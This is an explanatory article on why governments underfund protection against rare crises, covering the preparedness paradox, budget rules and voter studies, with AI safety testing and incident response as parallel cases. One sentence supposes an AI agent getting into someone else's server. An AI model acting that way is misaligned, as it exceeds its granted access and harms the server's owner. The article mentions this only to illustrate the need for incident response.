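# Why protection against rare crises is underfunded, and how AI safety evaluation and incident response are paid for

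## What is protective capacity, and why is its benefit hard to see?

Protective capacity is the staff, stocks, equipment and procedures that a government or company keeps ready to prevent or limit a harm that may not occur in a given year. An army's ammunition reserve costs money to buy, store and replace as it ages, and in most years soldiers fire only a few of the shells, in training. A flood warning system consists of river gauges, forecasters, a way to reach people at night, and residents who know where to go. A medical stockpile holds vaccines, drugs and masks against an epidemic, and much of it expires unused. A newer kind of protective capacity is a team that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models, checking for instance whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, or how easily a user can talk it out of refusing.

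All four cost about as much in a quiet year as in a terrible one. Nearly all of their benefit comes in the terrible year, which may fall under a different government or never arrive. Critics therefore often complain that governments spend too little on them and let them run down in favour of needs that are visible every year. The complaint is plausible, but it rests partly on arithmetic and partly on how voters behave, which researchers have had to measure.

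### Prevention, preparedness and relief

Prevention makes a disaster less likely or less damaging. Preparedness means getting ready to respond to it, and relief means paying for recovery afterwards. These terms are adapted from disaster management, where a working group of government experts drew up definitions for the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the group's report in February 2017, according to *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office.

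The group listed dams, embankments, bans on building in high-risk zones, and vaccination under prevention. It used "mitigation" for lessening a harm that will still happen, which budget debates usually count as prevention. Preparedness included contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises. The UN uses "relief" more narrowly, to mean the emergency response itself. The experts acknowledged that response and recovery overlap, with temporary housing, for example, belonging to both.

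Prevention rarely removes the need for preparedness. The United Nations uses the term "residual risk" for the danger that remains after effective preventive measures are in place, and says governments must maintain emergency capacity for it. For example, a town with a good embankment still needs a warning system in case a flood rises above it.

AI safety work can be divided in a similar way. AI safety evaluation means testing a model, before or after release, for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. Testers might check whether a model can break into machines on a sealed practice network, or spend weeks looking for ways round its refusals. Most of this testing is prevention, because a developer who learns of a fault in time can repair it or hold the model back.

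AI incident response means detecting, reporting, containing, investigating and recovering from harm or near-harm caused by an AI system. If an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) gets into someone else's server, somebody has to notice, cut off its access, work out what it touched and tell the owner. Preparedness means keeping people trained and on call to do this.

### Why the benefit is hard to see

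The capacity to protect against a once-in-fifty-years flood can go unused for an official's whole career, whereas passengers use a bus service every morning and complain within the hour when it fails. Because such floods are rare, the benefit of preparing for them is delayed, and managers have very little experience to learn from.

When protective capacity works, there may be no event to point to. An outbreak that health workers contain at six cases is a minor news item. The people who would otherwise have died don't know they were saved, so they can't thank anyone or vote on that basis.

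Nobody observes what would have happened without the protection, even when a disaster occurs. Suppose a flood kills 40 people in a town where it would have killed 100 without warning sirens. Newspapers report the 40 deaths, and investigators reasonably ask why the sirens didn't save those people, but nobody records that the sirens saved 60 others.

Together these features produce the preparedness paradox, in which protection prevents harm and people take the absence of harm as proof that the protection was unnecessary. The standard example is the Y2K bug. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so computers might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate interest or stop working. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) reports that American organisations spent an estimated $100 billion on repairs, and The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug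 was a hoax* puts the total cost at around $300 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax.

The paradox alone doesn't show that the programmers were right, because a quiet outcome is equally consistent with a danger that people averted and one that was never serious. As Uenuma notes, doomsayers and naysayers could both claim that events had proved them right. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's preparations, argued that companies do not spend $100 billion on a problem they consider trivial. The spending is decent evidence that companies believed the problem was serious, but weaker evidence that they were correct, since a firm may also spend heavily to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment.

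A better argument from the sceptics was that South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little about the bug and had little trouble. The Conversation attributes this to the software patches that suppliers sent out worldwide, which let the unprepared benefit from the work of the prepared. This is surely part of the answer, but those patches would not have fixed software that organisations wrote for themselves, such as a Russian factory's own payroll program, and the article doesn't estimate how much software was of each kind. Its appeal to code reviews and preparedness exercises is stronger, because they can expose a fault before it does damage. A few faults still caused problems, and Uenuma mentions a malfunction at a nuclear plant in Tennessee and a video shop that charged a customer a century of late fees. Some of the repair work was therefore plainly necessary, but a calm New Year's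 Day doesn't show whether the last few billion dollars were needed.

### A minister's four-year term

The numbers in this example are invented. A country faces a disaster that has a 2% chance of striking in any year and costs $10 billion when it does. A protective capacity costing $20 million a year would cut the loss by 30%, or $3 billion. Its average yearly benefit is therefore

$$0.02 \times 0.30 \times \$10\text{ billion} = \$60\text{ million},$$

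three times what it costs.

Suppose a minister abolishes it for a four-year term. This saves $80 million but raises expected losses by $240 million, or $60 million a year. However, the chance that all four years pass without a disaster is 0.98 to the fourth power, or about 92%. In that case, the minister has $80 million to spend on something voters can see, and can truthfully say that nothing went wrong.

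In the other 8% of cases, the country suffers a $10 billion disaster instead of a $7 billion one. Even then, the public sees only the $10 billion loss, so blame depends on somebody tracing the extra $3 billion to an old budget decision.

On the same figures, years without a disaster are weak evidence about the yearly chance of one. If an official believes that chance is 0.5% rather than 2%, the capacity is worth only $15 million a year by that estimate, which is less than it costs, and abolishing it is the right decision. (The break-even chance is about 0.67%.) Four years without a disaster would barely help the official check this belief, because the probability of such a run is 92% if the yearly chance is 2% and 98% if it is 0.5%. Over forty years the probabilities are 45% and 82%, so even a working lifetime without a disaster would favour the lower estimate by slightly less than two to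 one.

The benefit of prevention is even harder to see. Suppose the $20 million doesn't change the damage a crisis does but lowers its yearly chance from 2% to 1.4%. The average benefit is again $60 million. But if the minister doesn't spend the money, the odds of a quiet term fall only from about 94.5% to 92%, a difference no voter could detect by watching.

The example assumes that each year's risk is independent. It also values a small chance of ruin at its average loss, though many people would pay more than that to avoid a catastrophe. And it doesn't show that real ministers give in to the temptation it describes. Some officials care what happens after they leave, and some fear the 8% chance of a crisis much more than they value the 92% chance of avoiding one.

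### What "underfunded" means

A protective capacity is underfunded when the next dollar spent on it would avert more than a dollar of harm. Economists call the benefit of the next unit of spending the marginal benefit, which can differ widely from the average benefit of everything spent so far. In the example, the first $20 million averts $60 million of expected harm. Suppose the agency asks for a second $20 million, which would cut the loss by another 5% of the original $10 billion, a benefit worth $10 million a year. The finance ministry should refuse because the benefit is less than the spending, even though the agency's average return would still look healthy at $70 million for $40 million.

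So whether an agency gets the money it requests doesn't settle whether protection is underfunded. A refusal may be justified, because agencies ask for more than they expect to get and an agency head sees the uses of money in only one field. A timid agency can also receive everything it asked for and still leave cheap, valuable protection unbought. The size of the possible disaster doesn't settle the question either, because even when a catastrophe would be enormous, the next dollar may be useless against it if nobody knows what to buy.

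Marginal benefit can also change in jumps. The United Nations describes a warning system as four linked elements: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and people's readiness to act on it. If one element fails, the whole system can fail. A department that keeps its gauges and forecasters but dismisses the two people who maintain the telephone alert list might save 5% of its budget and lose most of the protection. The last dollars cut can be the most valuable ones, which the average benefit per dollar would not show. Estimating any of these benefits requires putting a price on harm that has not happened, which has its own methods and disputes.

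### How the money moves

In the United States, a programme generally needs both an authorisation from Congress, which permits the programme and may name a sum, and an appropriation, which provides the money by allowing an agency to commit the Treasury to payments. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023), a guide from Congress's research service, explains that an authorisation provides no funding by itself and that Congress need not fund everything it authorises. Under House and Senate rules, any sum in the authorisation serves as a ceiling. If a bill authorises $50 million for a testing centre, the centre may therefore receive $10 million or nothing.

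Appropriations usually cover a single year, and agencies may spend them only on their designated purposes, though these can be broad. Congress typically gives each account a lump sum, and its committees put more detailed instructions in accompanying reports. Agencies tend to follow these instructions, although most are not legally binding. A small protective team funded from a large account may therefore have no legal right to any particular amount.

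If Congress has not finished its spending bills by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at last year's funding level until a new budget passes. It did so in all but 3 of the 46 years covered by *Federal Budget* (2022), from GAO, Congress's audit office. Most continuing resolutions also bar agencies from starting new programmes, so an established stockpile keeps its money, less inflation, while a capacity due to begin this year has to wait. Agencies may also slow hiring and contract awards, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026).

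Protective programmes can evidently escape the spending freeze in a continuing resolution when they have a powerful enough sponsor, because Congress can write in exceptions, known as anomalies. The resolution in force at the start of December 2026 holds most programmes at the previous year's level but makes exceptions for the Disaster Relief Fund and for fighting wildfires, among others, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). It expires on 11 December. The White House budget office has asked for exceptions in a successor that would run to 31 March 2027. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), by the law firm Akin, summarises the list, which includes $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project and more than $20 billion for submarines.

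Relief can also be funded through supplemental appropriations. Saturno and Lynch describe these as appropriations Congress passes during the year for urgent and unanticipated needs such as natural disasters, often without the usual committee drafting. Relief after a flood easily fits that description, but protection against a flood that may happen in the next fifty years has to be funded through the ordinary budget.

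Ring-fenced funding is money that the recipient may legally spend on only one purpose. In 2003 a British minister, Nick Raynsford, told Parliament that his department had lifted the restrictions on a range of grants to well-rated councils, with exceptions that included flood defence (Hansard, 2003). The Treasury later relaxed the rules on £1.7 billion of funding so that councils could choose where to make £1.165 billion of cuts, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Treasury relaxes ring fencing*.

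A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry that pays for the industry's oversight or for a rescue fund. British budget rules place most spending under departmental limits that the government sets in periodic spending reviews. HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) puts certain levy-funded bodies outside those limits. These bodies do not have to compete with schools and prisons for capped funds, although the Treasury must still approve any increase in their spending.

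## Do voters reward spending on prevention?

The minister in the invented example could abolish a worthwhile protective capacity and would probably escape blame. Real politicians face the same temptation only if voters give them little credit for maintaining one. Political scientists have looked for that credit in election returns and opinion surveys, and their findings seem to conflict. US presidents' parties gained votes in counties that received disaster relief, but gained none from spending on protection. Yet most Americans say in surveys that they want the government to spend money before a disaster rather than after it.

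### Votes for relief, but not for preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) provides the best-known evidence on how people vote. It matches federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the 3,141 US counties (Alaska doesn't report its votes by county). For each of the five elections, it adds up the spending in each county over the previous three years. Relief includes payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. The "preparedness" category includes fire training and earthquake planning, as well as flood works by the Army Corps of Engineers, which would normally count as prevention.

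A simple comparison of counties would mislead. A county on the Gulf coast gets a lot of relief and may also lean Republican for reasons that have nothing to do with storms. Healy and Malhotra therefore used county fixed effects, which remove whatever stays constant about a county across the five elections, and year fixed effects, which remove whatever moved the whole country in one year, such as a recession. In effect, they asked whether a county swung further towards the president's party than other counties did when it had received more money than usual. Their model was

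$$V_{ct} = \alpha + \gamma_c + \eta_t + \beta_1 D_{ct} + \beta_2 R_{ct} + \beta_3 P_{ct} + \beta_4 V_{c,t-1} + u_{ct}$$

*V* is the percentage of the vote that the president's party won in county *c* at election *t*, γ and η are the county and year effects, and *u* is the error. *D*, *R* and *P* are disaster damage, relief and preparedness, each measured as the logarithm of one plus dollars per resident. The logarithm keeps a few counties with very large payments from dominating the result.

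The coefficient on relief spending was clearly above zero, at 0.347 (standard error 0.116), while the coefficient on preparedness spending was indistinguishable from zero, at −0.11 (standard error 0.087). When Healy and Malhotra added preparedness spending from the previous term to the model, the coefficients became 0.454 for relief and −0.136 for preparedness. They also rejected the hypothesis that relief and preparedness spending have the same effect on votes.

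On the larger estimate, raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra's model predicts that a 1% increase in national relief spending over a four-year term, about $122 million, would gain the party 4,500 votes out of roughly 100 million, or about $27,000 of relief per vote.

The study's main weakness is that the government did not hand out relief at random. Counties that had given the president's party one more percentage point of the vote in the previous election received about 1.8% more relief. The model controls for the previous vote, but an administration might also send more relief to places where its support was already rising. The estimated reward for relief would then be too large, because it would include votes the party would have gained anyway, but this wouldn't explain why voters didn't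 reward preparedness spending.

Federal spending shifted from preparedness towards relief, as one would expect from these incentives. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent $0.28 on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and by the 2004 election it was spending $0.05. Excluding a programme of grants to fire departments, most of which were related to terrorism, the 2004 figure was $0.01.

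However, the ratio fell mainly because relief grew, from $5.00 to $68.18 per person. Preparedness spending rose from $1.41 to $3.55 per person if the firefighting grants are counted, and fell to $0.53 if they aren't. Vote-seeking is only one possible reason for the shift. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told Healy and Malhotra that after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew, critics focused on the government's failures to help victims. An agency that takes such criticism seriously will spend more on relief even if it isn't thinking about elections.

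### What voters were responding to

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but they found that money spent in the year before an election won no more votes than money spent earlier, which is evidence against short memories. In Germany, Bechtel and Hainmueller found that the government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote by 7 percentage points in affected areas that year. About a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election, and none remained by 2009. They treat these figures as an upper bound. They measured gratitude for flood relief rather than support for prevention, but their results suggest that some voters can remember a benefit for three years.

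Healy and Malhotra found that voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term either. They tested these projects, about 45% of preparedness spending, separately because voters might credit the wrong president for longer ones. The test is weaker than it looks, since a levee finished in one term may hold back its first flood ten years later. They also found no sign that voters rewarded preparedness once spending passed some threshold, as they might if they noticed only the largest projects.

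What did make a difference was who received the money. Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from spending on collective purposes, and estimated all four effects together:

| Type of spending | Effect on the president's party's vote | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relief paid to individuals | 0.522 | 0.129 |
| Relief for collective purposes | −0.051 | 0.160 |
| Preparedness paid to individuals | −0.130 | 0.514 |
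| Preparedness for collective purposes | −0.101 | 0.087 |

Voters apparently rewarded relief paid to individuals, such as a cheque to a farmer for a ruined crop, but not relief spent on public works, such as money for a town to clear fallen trees. The contrast between relief and preparedness is therefore largely a contrast between personal payments and public works, and almost all protection consists of public works.

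The data can't show whether voters would reward protection that came as a personal payment, such as a grant to raise a house above flood level. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, and the standard error is too large to rule out an effect equal to that of relief cheques. Healy and Malhotra wrote that voters appear not to value preparedness spending "under any circumstances", but they also cautioned against strong statements on this point, and the data better support that caution.

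Selfishness could explain why voters reward cheques, but so could visibility, since a cheque is the form of government spending that its recipient is least likely to overlook. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, so they couldn't tell whether voters knew about a new levee and didn't care, or had never heard of it. They did find one hint that publicity matters. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the swing in those counties was 1.9 points more favourable to the Democrats than elsewhere. But FEMA had chosen the communities, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

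Relief spending doesn't always win votes either. The federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters had already formed their opinion from early coverage of the botched rescue effort.

### What people say they want

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, objected that this research had inferred voters' preferences from their votes. They asked people directly in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. A survey firm recruited the participants, who were not a random sample, and the researchers weighted the answers to resemble the adult population. They defined prevention as the government spending ahead to prevent a future disaster, which is broad enough to include preparedness.

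In a 2021 survey, 69% of respondents said prevention should come before relief, 20% said relief should come first, and 11% gave another answer. Majorities of Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. When respondents were asked how much to spend on each and reminded that spending much more might require a tax increase, 29% wanted to spend "much more" on prevention, 7 points above the share for relief.

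In 2021 the country was still in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic, which could have made prevention unusually popular. The share putting it first was about 5 points lower in 2023. In that survey, the researchers also asked some people only about natural disasters, and about 59% of them put prevention first. Among those asked only about public health disasters, about 67% did. The 59% figure is the fairer comparison with the election results, which concerned natural disasters.

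People often agree with whatever sounds prudent, so Gilens and colleagues tested how firm these opinions were. Before mentioning prevention, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. They also showed everyone nine reasons to put prevention first and ten reasons to put relief first, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had so far seen only the arguments for it, and 0.72 among those who had also seen the opposing arguments. The figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. This is reasonable evidence that people mean what they say, at least in the sense that reading a few counterarguments doesn't change their minds.

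The experiment that bears most directly on elections asked people to imagine a governor seeking a second term. Each respondent rated four versions of the governor: one who had increased spending on prevention, one who had increased it on relief, one who had done both and one who had done neither. Increases always came with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. On a scale from 0 (definitely would not vote for the governor) to 1 (definitely would), spending more on prevention raised the average rating by 0.129, compared with 0.039 for relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

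These results run against the county results. But respondents were also told to imagine that they had, or had not, voted for this governor last time, and that changed the average rating by only 0.041, whereas in the real elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, a county's previous vote for the president's party predicted its next one almost point for point. The imaginary governor had no party, no record on the economy and no opponent. Respondents had also apparently just read the list of reasons for prevention, including a claim that every dollar saves $15 (an estimate from Healy and Malhotra). The experiment shows which spending decision people prefer when they know little else about a candidate, but not how many votes that decision would win in a real campaign.

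Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at how people had voted on real spending. They searched a national database for state ballot measures on natural disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022 and found 12. Eleven were general-election referendums that legislatures had put to voters. Nine of those 11 passed (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. For example, New Jersey voters approved $400 million for dams and flood control, and Texas voters approved about $800 million for flood projects.

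With only eleven cases, the pass rate would have dropped to 73% if one more measure had failed. Two of the nine that passed are also arguably not prevention. A Louisiana measure let the state draw on a reserve fund for the costs of federally declared disasters, and a Missouri measure created a reserve for emergencies, so both look more like ways of paying for response or relief. Without them, seven of nine measures passed, which is still about average. The safest reading is that voters treat prevention measures much like any others. This casts doubt on the idea that they oppose paying for protection, although legislatures may choose moments when a measure is likely to pass. California's $4 billion flood-control bond won 64% of the vote in 2006, the year after Katrina.

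### How to divide $100 million

Both sides have used another survey as evidence. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. Among respondents who received no extra information, the median share given to preparedness was 48%.

Bechtel and Mannino noted that 48% was significantly below 50%, and wrote of "mass opposition" to long-term investment in preparedness. Gilens and colleagues interpreted the same figure as mass support, because it is far more than the share the government devotes to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino found that federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. At that ratio, preparedness would get about $3 million of the $100 million.

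The disagreement is over whether to compare the 48% with an even split or with actual spending. Nobody has shown that half is the right share, and a person could sensibly give preparedness 40% while wanting ten times what it gets now. Actual spending is a better comparison for judging whether public opinion holds budgets down. But the question didn't include current spending, and someone with no opinion might well split the money about evenly. The 48% is therefore poor evidence of opposition and only modest evidence of support.

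The survey's experiment is more informative. Bechtel and Mannino had a random third of respondents read that preparedness strongly reduces future damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the control group, which gave it $44 million on average. Another third read about the kinds of relief the government can provide, and their answers hardly differed from the control group's.

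Bechtel and Mannino concluded that some reluctance to fund preparedness comes from underestimating how well it works. The results fit that conclusion, but the passage also told readers that preparedness is much cheaper than relief, and some may have answered as they thought they were expected to. The effect was also small, since a claim that preparedness could have prevented 93% of the cost of the country's most famous hurricane shifted about 5% of the money toward preparedness.

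They also asked people about a proposed dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million, on a river that floods once every ten years. They set its price at random to $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support on a 100-point scale was about 68 when the dam cost $2 million and about 63 when it cost $14 million, a difference of less than 5 points. This suggests that most people were expressing a general attitude to flood protection and not weighing costs against benefits.

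People affected by disasters, according to either their own reports or county records, were no more willing than others to fund preparedness. People who described themselves as patient gave preparedness about $2 million more. Gilens and colleagues similarly found that people who had experienced a disaster were slightly more supportive of spending on both prevention and relief, but were not more likely to prefer prevention to relief.

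### Do the findings conflict?

The evidence conflicts on what voters want. Surveys and ballot measures give good reason to think Healy and Malhotra were wrong to write that "voters seem interested only in the cure". Their evidence was votes for president, which are a very indirect measure of opinions about prevention, such as building levees.

The findings on what politicians gain are compatible. Support for prevention earns a politician a vote only if the voter hears about the spending, connects it with that politician, and cares about it enough for it to outweigh other reasons for voting. Gilens and colleagues told respondents about the spending, linked it to a politician, and gave them almost nothing else to weigh. Healy and Malhotra observed only the end result, in counties where any of these steps might have failed.

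A likely explanation is that voters don't know about the spending. In the three years before the 1988 election, federal preparedness spending came to $1.41 per person, which few people would notice unless someone told them. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, so they may not tell voters about it. Ballot measures fit this explanation because the ballot paper states what voters would be paying for. But none of these researchers measured what voters knew about their own government's protective spending, so this is only a plausible guess. Voters may instead know roughly what their government is doing, approve of it, and care more about taxes or abortion.

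The studies also differ in the office they cover, with the county study looking at presidents and federal money and the survey experiment looking at governors. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters rewarded governors for federal disaster spending and found no significant effect, but they didn't study what states spent from their own budgets. Their estimates for senators were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

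In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, one of the three survey researchers, says officials are wrong if they assume voters won't reward them for prevention. The article cites referendums as proof that Americans vote for candidates who favour prevention. This overstates the evidence, because the referendums had no candidates and the candidates in the survey were imaginary. The only real incumbents in these studies got no measurable reward for preparedness. An official who spends on protection and makes sure voters hear about it may do better, but the main real-world evidence for that so far is the uncertain result from Project Impact.

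### Public concern about AI

In February 2026, 63% of US adults said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A YouGov (2026) poll in late May and early June found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought it was advancing too quickly.

Someone who says this may want the government to pay for AI safety evaluation, but may equally be worried about jobs. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Testing models for dangerous abilities would not help a worker who expects a model to replace her. A question about the pace of AI also leaves out costs and candidates, so the answers don't show whether people would accept higher taxes for a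 testing agency or vote for whoever funded it.

The disaster studies offer a rough guide, but their findings point in different directions. A government testing team makes no payments to individuals, so it resembles the collective preparedness that won presidents no votes. The governor experiment suggests that voters might reward such a team if a politician told them about it and they understood its purpose. Voters may find this harder to understand than flood protection, since most people know what a levee does but few know what an AI evaluation involves.

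Distrust of government could also be an obstacle. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that 63% of registered voters polled lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. For disasters, however, Gilens and colleagues found that a strong majority of people with little trust in the federal government still wanted it to put prevention ahead of relief, and about half wanted it to spend more on prevention.

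## Why might governments neglect protection that voters want?

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to spend money before disasters strike, yet presidents gained no votes when they did so. Voters may not know about the spending, but theorists have proposed other explanations, some of which don't involve voters at all. The remedy depends on the explanation. Advertising a new levee should help a politician if voters haven't heard about it, but the politician could lose votes if they suspect that somebody is skimming money from the project.

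### The visibility effect

Governments do many things at once, and voters judge them on all the results together. *Democracy, visibility and public good provision* (Mani and Mukand, 2007) calls a public good less visible when voters can learn less about the government's competence from its results. The visibility effect is the tendency of governments to shift their budgets towards more visible goods.

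In their model, a government provides two goods, A and B. The result for each good *j* is

$$z_j = \tau + e_j + \epsilon_j$$

Here *z* is the result that voters see, τ is the government's competence, *e* is the money and effort it puts into that good, and ε is luck. Luck averages zero for both goods but varies more for B. Voters can't see *e*, and nobody, including the government, knows τ.

"Luck" covers anything that makes results a less reliable sign of competence. Some results are hard to measure. Literacy is easy to measure, but it depends on parents and teachers as well as the government. A government team that tests AI models has the same difficulty, because whether a model does harm also depends on the company that built it and the people who use it.

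At election time, voters guess how much effort the government put into each good, subtract that from the result, and treat the rest as evidence of competence. They re-elect the government if it seems better than an average challenger, after allowing for charisma. The government wants to stay in office with as little effort as possible, so it puts its effort where a little more would most improve its reputation.

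A simplified calculation illustrates the effect. Suppose voters judge each result on its own. The weight they should put on it is the variance of competence divided by that variance plus the variance of luck. If competence has a variance of 1 and luck has a variance of 0.25 for A and 4 for B, the weights are

$$\frac{1}{1+0.25} = 0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+4} = 0.2$$

Equal spending therefore earns the government four times as much credit on the visible good.

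The gap in credit is wider in the full model because voters see both results at once and rely mostly on the better measure of competence. They weight each result by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of luck. With the same numbers, the precisions are 4 and 0.25, so the more precise result earns 16 times as much credit.

In Mani and Mukand's model, the benefit voters get from each good has no effect on this ratio, so the government would spend more on A even if voters got nothing from it. Voters correctly guess that the government favours A. But a government that quietly moved money to B would produce a worse result for A than voters expected, and would look incompetent. The result is this extreme because the politicians in the model care only about keeping office and avoiding effort. Officials who also cared about the public would spend more on B, though they would still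 have an incentive to favour A.

Protection against rare crises can be the more visible good. In Mani and Mukand's main example, the visible good is famine prevention, and the less visible one is the prevention of everyday malnutrition, which kills far more people. Famine deaths are concentrated in one place and time, so voters can easily blame the government. Mani and Mukand cite an estimate that, of the roughly 70 million people who died in famines in the twentieth century, fewer than 100,000 lived in democracies. They also quote the economist Amartya Sen's observation that India had avoided famine since independence while a third of its rural population went persistently hungry.

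So voters can still judge protection against rare crises, depending on whether a failure would clearly be the government's fault and how much they can learn before one happens. After a year without a flood, voters know almost nothing about the flood defences, because there would probably have been no flood under a careless government either. The model captures this only roughly, because it assumes that luck follows the same bell-shaped distribution at all times. With a levee, voters learn nothing about its builders for decades and then a great deal in one night.

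### Democracy and low expectations

More democracy may increase the less visible good only a little, or not at all. Mani and Mukand model democracy as the probability that the government has to face an election. As that probability rises, the government makes more effort overall, but the gap between the visible and the less visible good widens if the two compete for resources and costs don't rise too steeply. They cite a cross-country study by Gauri and Khaleghian in which democracies had poorer immunisation coverage than autocracies. This fits the prediction, but democracies and autocracies differ in many other ways.

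The obvious objection is that Denmark is very democratic and has good schools and clinics. Mani and Mukand respond by changing one assumption about good B, so that competence and effort multiply each other:

$$z_B = \tau(e_B + k) + e_B + \epsilon_B$$

The constant *k* is the part of competence that affects results even without effort. A capable government now gets more out of each unit of effort, so voters can learn more about its competence from results when it is trying hard. If voters expect little effort, they attribute a good result to luck, and the government has no reason to try. If they expect a serious effort, they give the government credit for good results, which makes the effort worthwhile. Either situation can sustain itself, which economists call multiple equilibria.

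In this version, the precision of the result is $(e_B^* + k)^2$ divided by the variance of luck, where $e_B^*$ is the effort voters expect. If the variance of luck is 4, as before, and *k* is 1, the precision is 0.25 when voters expect no effort. When they expect 3 units, it is 4, as high as for the visible good. Whether a government would supply 3 units depends on its costs.

If a country starts with no effort on B, more democracy at first widens the gap between the goods. Past some intermediate level, the electoral incentive is strong enough to get the country out of the trap, and the gap narrows. Mani and Mukand suggest that public campaigns could have a similar effect by raising expectations. They point to Sri Lanka, which did much better than India on health and education at a similar level of democracy. However, the theory is hard to refute without an independent measure of what voters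 expected, because it allows both neglect and good provision in similar countries.

### When spending looks suspicious

In the visibility model, voters ignore protective spending because they can't learn much from its results. Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) proposes that voters may punish incumbents for it. In its model, fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for the public, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would vote against one who spent more.

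This result depends on the assumption that politicians have private information about their own motives. Voters who see a bigger flood budget can't tell whether the official responsible is worried about floods or wants to help a friend in the construction business.

A small example with invented numbers, much simpler than the published model, shows how this could produce underspending. Suppose nine officials in ten are honest and one in ten is corrupt and profits from contracts. An honest official raises the flood budget only when the danger justifies it, which is in one term out of ten. A corrupt official always raises it. Out of 100 officials, 9 honest ones and 10 corrupt ones raise the budget, so an official who raises it is more likely than not to be corrupt. A challenger has only a 10% chance of being corrupt, so voters do best to replace an incumbent who raised the budget.

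Honest officials can foresee this, so they leave the budget alone even when the danger is real. Corrupt officials do the same if they value staying in office. Voters know the budget is too low, but any replacement for the incumbent would face the same incentive. That incentive disappears if voters can see officials' motives, or if nobody can profit from the spending.

UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a laboratory experiment by Talbot Andrews and colleagues that tested part of this idea. Thirty students in groups of five played for real money. Some played citizens, who could pay towards preventing a simulated disaster, and others played leaders, who knew the true cost and could exaggerate it. When leaders stood to gain from overpayment, citizens trusted them less and contributed less.

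This supports the assumption that people hold back when they suspect a leader's motives. It doesn't test whether they would vote out a leader who spent more, and it involved only thirty students. Andrews suggests committing funds to specific uses in advance. She cites a small Oklahoma town where, she says, a mayor embezzled $4 million of prevention money whose uses were loosely defined.

The survey evidence weighs against a strong version of the theory. When Gilens and colleagues described imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention, respondents became more willing to vote for them. But by presenting the spending as prevention, the researchers in effect vouched for it, an assurance that voters reading about a real contract don't have.

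Officials may also neglect protection because they fear looking foolish if it proves unnecessary. In *To Act or not to Act?*, Fishman and Klunover (2020) consider an incumbent who must decide whether to pay for measures that would prevent a disaster. She loses the election if she does nothing and disaster strikes, or if she acts and voters later discover that no disaster was coming.

Let *p* be the chance of a disaster as she sees it, and *y* the chance that voters never learn whether the measures were necessary. Doing nothing costs her the election with probability *p*, and acting costs her the election with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*). She therefore acts only when

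$$p > \frac{1-y}{2-y}$$

If voters always find out when an alarm was false, the politician acts only when the probability of disaster exceeds 50%. Yet a measure that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is worth taking whenever that probability exceeds 10%. The model therefore predicts serious neglect where false alarms are easy to recognise, as when a mayor evacuates a city and the hurricane veers out to sea.

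In Fishman and Klunover's model, if voters never find out, the incumbent's threshold for acting falls to zero and she acts against even remote dangers. This is the opposite of what the preparedness paradox predicts. Voters in the model give her the benefit of the doubt because they know that a well-informed official is more likely to act when the danger is high. The two accounts differ on how people interpret a quiet year, which researchers could measure directly.

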